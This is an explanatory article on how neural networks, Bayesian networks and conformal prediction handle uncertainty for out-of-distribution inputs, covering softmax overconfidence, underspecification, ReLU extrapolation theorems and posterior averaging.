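# Bayesian and conformal uncertainty for inputs far from the training data

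## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what should a model say about it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data. The trained network accepts any input in the right format. A network trained to tell cat photographs from dog photographs takes in a grid of pixel values, so it also returns "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an airplane or for random static.

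An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. A distribution's support is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability, and the clearest OOD inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution. Developers have only a finite sample from that distribution, so where its support ends is partly a matter of judgement. They have often made a "closed-world assumption" that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list ways this assumption fails for vehicles and robots, including sensor failures, fog thicker than anyone planned for, and people taking a car built for American roads to Britain.

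Two families of methods quantify the uncertainty in a network's answers. Bayesian methods average over many networks that fit the training data. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples to turn any model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The two behave quite differently on out-of-distribution inputs, for reasons that follow from a few definitions.

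### Inputs with a correct label and inputs without one

Blurring a photograph of a cat changes the input but not the correct answer. This is usually called covariate shift, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the distribution of answers given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on photographs and used on cartoons. Strictly, the term describes a population of inputs rather than a single input, and the shift need not involve anything new. If night scenes make up 5% of the training data and 60% of what the camera later records, the distribution has shifted even though every scene lies within the support of the training distribution.

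Other inputs fall where there are few or no training examples. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign detector for European roads and a rare sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign has a correct label, and the designers meant the system to handle it, but the data barely constrain the network's output. The problem is simplest when the model predicts a number. If someone has measured the strength of a material between 0 and 100 degrees and wants the strength at 300, there is a right answer, but many curves that pass through the measurements give different values at 300.

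A shoe shown to a classifier of handwritten digits has no correct label. The arrival of new categories like this is commonly called semantic shift. Manchingal (2025) tests this case in *Epistemic Deep Learning* by comparing a classifier's outputs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with its outputs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and shoes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. An input can be far from the training data on both, such as a bicycle at night for a system trained in daylight on cars and pedestrians.

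A model should respond differently in each case. For the blurred cat, the best output is "cat", perhaps with a little less confidence. For the material at 300 degrees, it is a wide range of values. For the shoe, no digit is right, so the model should flag the input or pass it to a person. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish between generalising to unfamiliar inputs and detecting them, and show that the two aims can conflict. They trained one small image classifier in the ordinary way and another with "outlier exposure", which adds a set of unrelated images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new categories, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images that did have a correct label. This conflict arises because a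 network trained to give less confident predictions on unusual inputs will also do so on the blurred cat. The size of the drop was measured on one small network and may well differ elsewhere.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes one score per class, a number that can be positive or negative, and converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

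$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 widens the gaps and gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

A digit classifier's probabilities always add up to one over the ten digits, so when the input is a shoe, the closest it can come to "none of these" is to give each digit 0.1. An illegible digit should get similar probabilities, so this output doesn't distinguish uncertainty about which label applies from uncertainty about whether any label does. Li and colleagues found the same problem in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pictures that show several objects reasonably get uncertain predictions, although they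 come from the training distribution. Using the classifier's uncertainty to separate these pictures from pictures of new categories scored only around 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model can be given an extra class for "anything else", but that class may miss inputs that don't resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice.

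### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, which gives a deterministic network, also called a point estimate. Many other sets of weights would fit the training data about as well but may give different answers for inputs away from that data. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set with a probability distribution over all possible sets.

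The distribution chosen before any data come in is the prior. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for every weight, which favours small weights. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability which that set gives to the training answers, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is the posterior. To predict the answer $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all sets of weights $\theta$, each in proportion to its posterior probability given the training data $D$:

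$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The average is the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, so in practice people average over a sample of weights or over a simpler distribution that approximates the posterior. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, warn that such approximations can make the resulting probabilities inaccurate even with unlimited data.

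### Noise and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome and remains however much data one collects, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Its example compares a fair coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

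With a distribution over weights the two can be computed separately. The tool is the law of total variance, an identity that splits the spread of a quantity into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the noise each network predicts, averaged over the posterior. The epistemic term measures how much the networks' mean predictions differ.

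Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a posterior puts half its probability on each of two networks. If both networks give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the predictive probability is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the predictive probability and total variance are the same, but each network predicts a variance of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from disagreement between the networks. Splitting the variance this way distinguishes a coin toss from a word in an unknown language, which the predictive probability alone cannot do. For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually split entropy, another measure of spread, in the same way.

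This is why many people expect epistemic uncertainty to identify OOD inputs: networks that agree where they had data should disagree where they had none. Whether they do is a separate question, and the terms are less well defined than the formula suggests. What counts as irreducible depends on the set-up. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce the "irreducible" part, and a die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion. *Position* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty has conflicting definitions, as disagreement among models or as the number of models still plausible. If the evidence has ruled out all but two models, and those two contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum by the first definition and near its minimum by the second. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the computed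 terms are only estimates, sometimes very poor ones, of what more data would and would not resolve. It also lists as misleading the familiar claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The split is best read as describing a particular model and its posterior, not as a measurement of the world.

### Prediction sets, calibration and coverage

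A model can return a prediction set instead of one answer. The set consists of several labels, or an interval of values, and is meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability. The simplest way to build one is to use the model's own probabilities, which gives a credible set. A 90% credible set adds classes, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches at least 0.9. For the softmax output above (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), it contains the first two classes, which total 0.91.

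A credible set is only as reliable as the probabilities used to build it. A model is calibrated if events it gives probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 and 700 are right, it is overconfident by 0.1. The expected calibration error, a common summary, groups predictions by confidence and averages the sizes of these gaps, weighting each group by its number of predictions. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A digit classifier that gives every digit probability 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated if all ten digits are equally common, but it is right only a tenth of the time.

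For prediction sets, the corresponding notion is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Suppose a model predicts the prices of flats, and its errors are spread evenly up to 10,000 dollars in either direction for small flats and up to 50,000 for large ones. If 95% of sales are small flats, an interval of 9,375 dollars on either side of every prediction covers 90% of all sales, but 94% of the small flats and only 19% of the large ones. The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all inputs. Conditional coverage would require 90% at each particular input. Conditional coverage matters because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not on average.

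Coverage has no meaning when a digit classifier is shown a shoe, because no digit is the correct answer. Results about coverage on unfamiliar inputs therefore concern inputs that do have a correct answer, such as blurred images of cats or inputs from regions missing from the training data.

### One input or a population of inputs

A Bayesian 90% and a conformal 90% are probabilities of different things. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, set the two side by side. The Bayesian statement holds the training data $D$ and the input $x$ fixed:

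$$P\big(Y \in C(x) \mid x, D\big) \ge 0.9, \quad \text{with } Y \text{ drawn from the posterior predictive distribution}$$

Given the model and the prior, a Bayesian 90% credible set has, by construction, a 90% probability of containing the true value for this particular input. This does not guarantee how often such sets contain the true value in practice. If the model is wrong, they can contain it far less or far more than 90% of the time. Deliu and Liseo mention that clinical trials under the US drug regulator must explicitly show control of long-run error, even when their design is Bayesian.

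The conformal statement treats everything as random, the earlier cases as well as the new one:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 0.9$$

The conformal guarantee requires no correct model and no prior, only that the new case comes from the same source as the $n$ cases before it. But it describes the long-run frequency of success over a population, so it depends on what is in that population. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, prove that conformal sets can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation of input to answer stays the same. In the example of the flats, the basic conformal method gives every prediction the same margin, which settles near 9,375 dollars when 95% of the flats are small and near 40,000 dollars when half are small and half are large. The same small flat, with the same price, therefore gets a different margin in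 each market. A Bayesian model with the correct two error distributions would give that flat a margin of 9,000 dollars in either market.

Both statements are much less informative about inputs far from the training data. Few training examples affect the Bayesian probability there, so it depends mostly on the prior and the form of the network. The conformal frequency still holds for the original population, but such inputs almost never occur in that population.

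## Why are an ordinary network's answers unreliable far from its training data?

People sometimes say that a neural network answers "almost randomly" when an input is unlike its training data. This can mean that the answer has no reliable relation to the truth, that retraining the network would change it, or that the network is highly confident in it anyway. These are separate claims. For example, a classifier that outputs "cat" with 99% confidence for every strange image is confident and useless, but its answers aren't random, and retraining might not change them.

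The best established of the three problems is that an ordinary network's answers far from its training data have no dependable relation to the truth. Retraining the network also changes many of these answers. The third problem, high confidence in these answers, depends much more on the type of network and input than the other two do.

### Many functions fit the same data

Training constrains a network only where there are known answers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model that has two adjustable numbers: the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. A transmission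 rate of 0.3 with a ten-day illness and a rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But according to the model's equations, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the ten-day illness, and under 5% with the two-day one.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Training data leave far more undetermined in a network with millions of weights than in the epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use as an example.

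Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem, as Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show with a sine curve. Between −π and π, a certain polynomial follows the sine to within about 1%. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is almost 800. Suppose someone has $n$ noisy measurements from inside the range and must decide which of two such curves produced them. Whatever method they use, for at least one of the curves their chance of being right is at most

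$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the typical gap between the curves inside the range, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the limit is 0.69, when a coin toss would give 0.5. The limit holds for every way of choosing a model by its error on data from inside the range, including held-out data. Ten thousand measurements would settle this particular case, but there are always other pairs of curves that agree more closely inside the range and still separate outside it.

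Aguilar and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the sine curve, without noise. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% between π and 3π, on a scale where always answering zero would score 100%. When they gave an identical network sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x*, the error was 0.3% in both regions. The new inputs helped because the researchers already knew that the curve repeats. If the true curve had been the polynomial, the network with these inputs would have had an error of almost 100% outside the training range.

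Classifiers are also unreliable far from their training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits did poorly on printed ones, and that accuracy in its experiments fell as inputs moved further from the training data. Its explanation is that a network's prediction works like a weighted combination of corrections learned from the training examples, and an unfamiliar input is too different from all of those examples to receive a clear correction.

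### What retraining changes

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the training data fully determined the network's answer for a given input, changing the seed would not change that answer.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

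They also tried ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show everyday objects in varied positions and settings. Two copies gave different labels to 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of the ordinary test images that show the same kinds of object. This disagreement is large but far from random. The copies labeled only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly, yet two copies agreed on 49% on average, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 23%.

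Networks trained on the same data can learn the same mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps predict the label in those photographs, so every network trained on them can learn to rely on it and make mistakes when it is missing. Agreement among retrained networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

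Other cases are harder to spot in advance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights of the last stage of training. Two of the copies were almost identically calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth. A hospital that tested both copies on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

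More recent experiments also show large effects of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers, using examples up to length 35, and tested them at length 40. They repeated this with hundreds of seeds. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed, so almost no runs scored near the average. Larger networks succeeded more often.

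*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares two designs on a task in which a planner pushes an object into position. Across five seeds, the ordinary network's error grew by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees when the object had an orientation absent from training. The error of the alternative design, which has the geometry of rotation built in, changed by between −3.8 and +0.3 degrees. Five seeds are few, but the two ranges do not overlap. As with the sine curve, the designers supplied information that the training data did not determine.

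Retrained networks disagree even on familiar inputs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of chance at a time. Equally accurate networks disagreed about individual inputs in ordinary test data, and varying the starting weights often caused more disagreement than varying the order of the examples. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that language models trained from different seeds agree more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Their larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. Disagreement seems to increase gradually as data become scarce, rather than suddenly where the training distribution ends.

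### Confidence along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, confidence approaches 1 as almost any input moves farther from the training data. The proof is short and shows where the result applies.

The networks in question consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it; otherwise, the unit is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, each of the network's scores is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, one for each pattern of on and off units that can occur. Since the number of units is finite, so is the number of regions.

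Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is the slope of the score along the ray and $a_k$ is a constant. If class $k$ has the largest slope, its lead over every other class $l$ grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1:

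$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-[\alpha (s_k - s_l) + (a_k - a_l)]}} \longrightarrow 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

Suppose a network has two classes, and the gap between their logits is 0.5α − 1 when the input is scaled by α. At α = 4 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At α = 10 the confidence is 0.98, and at α = 20 it is 0.9999. The confidence rises only because the input gets larger, which is not further evidence for the predicted class.

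The theorem applies only to piecewise linear networks, which can include convolutions, pooling and most other common components of image classifiers. No two classes may have exactly the same weights on the input in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition, unless its output were constant. The theorem holds for "almost any input" because it excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. It also gives no distance at which confidence becomes high, and it applies only if inputs can grow without limit.

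Photographs can't be scaled up indefinitely, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually written as 0 and 1. The ray soon leaves the set of possible images, so the theorem does not directly apply, and the network's behavior within the permitted range has to be tested by experiment. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They then cut the scaled pixel values back to the permitted range, which leaves noise with very strong contrast. Both classifiers still gave over 95% confidence to about 99% or more of these images.

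High confidence on unfamiliar images is common but not universal. Results for less extreme inputs were mixed. The digit classifier had a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on pictures of clothing and shoes. Its confidence separated clothing from digits quite well, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was less useful. Its mean was higher on noise (0.83) than on photographs from other collections (0.74 to 0.80), even though noise resembles its training data least.

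The theorem's setting is closer to data without natural limits. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) were concerned with medical records, where one measurement may be far outside its usual range while the others look normal. They proved that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's prediction and uncertainty approach fixed values as a single feature becomes more extreme. The classifier may still be uncertain, but its uncertainty stops reflecting how unusual the input is.

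Temperature scaling is a popular correction for overconfidence. It divides all scores by a number $T$, chosen on held-out data, before applying the softmax. In the example above, $T = 10$ lowers the confidence at α = 20 from 0.9999 to 0.71. But at α = 200, it reduces the gap from 99 to 9.9, which still gives a confidence of 0.99995. Dividing by a fixed number therefore only moves the overconfidence further from the training data. A rule that rejects answers below a confidence threshold fails for the same reason, and a conformal set built from these probabilities may contain a single label. Averaging over many weight settings can do better, because uncertainty about the slopes also grows with distance.

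The theorem doesn't cover many newer networks, because they use layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard size. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the scores of such networks stay bounded, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. The bound may not help much in practice, since a gap of 10 between two classes' scores already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

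### A straight line or a constant

The regions of a ReLU network also explain what it does when it predicts a number. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curves and found that their predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range, where straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. The paper also proves that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any ray settles to a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance.

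In the earlier example of a material measured between 0 and 100 degrees, such a network would roughly continue the trend it had learned near 100. The prediction may be good if the material softens steadily up to 300 degrees, but it will be badly wrong if the material melts at 200, and nothing in the output will show the error. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks could extrapolate linear relations correctly if the training data covered every direction from the origin, but that the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

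Layer normalization changes how a network extrapolates. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small networks on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalization, the networks continued the local trend. With a single layer of it, anywhere in the network, the outputs soon levelled off. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this kind, the output averaged over random starting weights stays bounded however far away the input is. The proof depends on how gradient descent behaves, and they show that other weight settings, with the same normalization and an equally good fit, give unbounded outputs. Bounded outputs can also be wrong, as they were on the straight line, where the network without layer normalization correctly continued the trend.

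Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, for inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text, a network's predictions tend to drift towards the best constant answer it could give without looking at the input. For a classifier, this constant is the class frequencies in the training data, so a digit classifier would drift towards a probability of about 0.1 for each digit. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets with changes such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant.

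Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. During training, a layer's weights become sensitive to a fairly small set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal weakens as it passes from layer to layer. This leaves the effect of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In their networks, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant answer. The trend holds for averages over test sets and has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

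This can be useful if the constant is a safe answer. In one experiment, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. Guessing one of ten equally common classes without looking at the image would score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best blind choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict these scores abstained more often as Kang and colleagues made the images noisier. An ordinary classifier, whose training doesn't reward abstaining, almost never abstained.

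Far from the training data, confidence rises to 1 in one set of results and falls towards the class frequencies in another. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both findings are right in their own settings, because a plain ReLU network extends its last linear piece, while normalization and high-dimensional inputs favour a constant output. The studies also used different test inputs. Hein and colleagues made inputs larger without limit, which strengthens the signal in every layer. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image looked like and kept its pixels in the normal range, which tends to weaken the signal.

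*Exactness at Inference* considers a constant output in some respects more dangerous than an absurd one, because a plausible, middling number attracts less suspicion. That seems right for predicted numbers, but for a classifier it depends on the training data. If ten classes were equally common, the constant gives each a probability of 10%, which correctly expresses ignorance. If 95% of the scans in a training set were healthy, the constant is "healthy" with 95% confidence. In both cases the output is predictable rather than random, but it no longer depends on the input.

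### Single networks that lose confidence with distance

High confidence far from the data isn't unavoidable for a network with one fixed set of weights. The oldest design that avoids it is the radial basis function network, which computes each class's score as a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Each bump shrinks rapidly with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i} c_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

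Far from every training example all the scores are close to zero, so all $K$ classes get a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the bump heights $c$ of any two classes. Every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

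With ten classes, $A = 100$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to give every class a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The weakness is the measure of distance, since moving a photograph a few pixels to the left can change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows.

Another approach keeps the ordinary network but trains it to have low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the network's confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image, within limits, to make the network as confident as possible, then penalized its confidence on the altered image. The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

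| Images shown | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Accuracy on the test images hardly changed. Training on altered noise reduced overconfidence on noise and also on house numbers, but not on photographs that resemble the training data. The theorem still applied to the classifier trained this way. Scaling up noise still raised its confidence to 99.9%, though the median scaling factor needed was 45, compared with 8 for the ordinary classifier.

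An extra class for "anything else" has the same problem if its score is linear, because another class's score may have a steeper slope. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra score from the squares of the features in the network's last layer, with positive weights. Along a ray, the ordinary scores grow at most in proportion to α, while the extra score grows in proportion to α². For example, if the scores are 5α and 0.1α², the ordinary class leads by 50 to 10 at α = 10, the two are equal at α = 50, and the extra class leads by 1,000 to 500 at α = 100. Rashid and colleagues proved that the extra class eventually has the highest score for ReLU networks, under much the same conditions as Hein's theorem, but their proof doesn't establish how far along the ray this happens.

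The extra class was trained on 300,000 unrelated images, and the networks were then tested on inputs extremely far from the training data. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal inputs, ordinary networks wrongly accepted at least 99% of the distant ones, and networks with the squared score accepted none. Networks with a plain extra class failed completely in some runs and not at all in others.

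The squared score mattered much less on realistic unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary network wrongly accepted 51% of these images, while the network with the squared score accepted 6.0% and the one with a plain extra class accepted 5.7%. Nearly all of that improvement must come from the 300,000 extra images, so the weakness Li and colleagues found in extra classes remains.

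## How can a Bayesian network stay uncertain far from its training data?

A Bayesian network's prediction is an average over many networks, so it can be uncertain even when every network in the average is certain. Suppose 100 networks all fit the same photographs of cats and dogs. For a strange image, 60 of them give "cat" a probability close to 1, and the other 40 give it a probability close to 0. The average is about 0.6, whereas any one of them, used alone as a deterministic network, would be nearly certain. Each network may be as overconfident as Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts for ReLU networks, but the average is uncertain because the networks disagree.

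### Why the votes split away from the data

In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) treats calibration as counting the networks that explain the training data but predict a different class for the new input. There are few close to a training example, because a network that gets the example wrong has very little posterior probability. Farther away, the data rule out fewer of these networks.

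Fitting a straight line, $y = \theta_1 x + \theta_2$, to a single measurement, $y = 1$ at $x = 1/3$, shows how a model can stay uncertain away from its data. Every pair of weights with $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = 3$ fits the measurement exactly, so the data fix one combination of the weights and leave another free. In the free direction, the posterior keeps the full spread of the prior. Miani derives this for any model whose output is linear in its weights, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Real networks are only approximately linear in their weights, and only near the trained values.

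Suppose both weights have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and the measurement has no error. The posterior prediction then has a mean of $0.3x + 0.9$ and a standard deviation of $|3x - 1|/\sqrt{10}$. The standard deviation is zero at the measurement, 0.6 at $x = 1$, 9 at $x = 10$ and 95 at $x = 100$. If a positive $y$ means "cat" and a negative $y$ means "dog", about 62% of the lines predict "cat" far to the right and 38% predict "dog".

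A single network trained to output its own uncertainty can report too little of it far from the training data. Miani trained a network to turn points in a plane into images of handwritten digits and to output a variance for each image. The variances were sensible at the training points, but the lowest average variance in the plotted region was far from all of them. When Miani instead computed the variance from a distribution over the weights, it was sensible both near the data and away from them. The demonstration covered only one simple problem, but the first method's failure has a general cause, which is that a network's variance output extrapolates as unreliably as its other outputs.

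### Measuring the disagreement

In bits, the entropy of a classifier's probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The entropy of a Bayesian prediction splits into two parts, as Haußmann and colleagues set out:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

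As in the split of the variance, the first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second comes from their disagreement. The table shows three cases with two equally probable networks and two classes.

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
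| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The last row is the extreme case of a split vote far from the data. Mutual information equals how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the correct label. In the last row, the label would eliminate one of the two networks, but in the first row it would eliminate neither, since both give every label the same probability. People therefore use mutual information to choose which examples to label next.

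The expected entropy measures noise in the outcome only if the individual networks are well calibrated. Haußmann and colleagues warn that a poor approximation to the posterior can produce individual networks that are too uncertain. Some of the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is then counted as noise, and the mutual information is too small.

### Where the voters come from

Practical approximations to the posterior differ in how they choose the sets of weights whose predictions are averaged. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With enough steps, the sample can match the posterior as closely as desired, but each step requires several passes over the full training set, so researchers use the method mainly as a reference on small problems.

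Variational inference uses a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the weights of a trained network. The curve is narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsens the fit and wide in directions where it doesn't.

Two other methods are easier to add to ordinary training. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, trained from different starting weights, whose predictions count equally. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the network processes an input, so repeated passes give the predictions of slightly different networks.

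The main obstacle for the bell-curve methods is the number of weights. A bell curve over a million weights needs a million-by-million table of variances and covariances. A common shortcut is to apply the method only to the last layer and leave the earlier layers fixed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists two limits of doing this with Laplace: it assumes that the posterior has a single peak, and it ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers discard the information that makes an input unusual, a distribution over the last layer cannot recover it.

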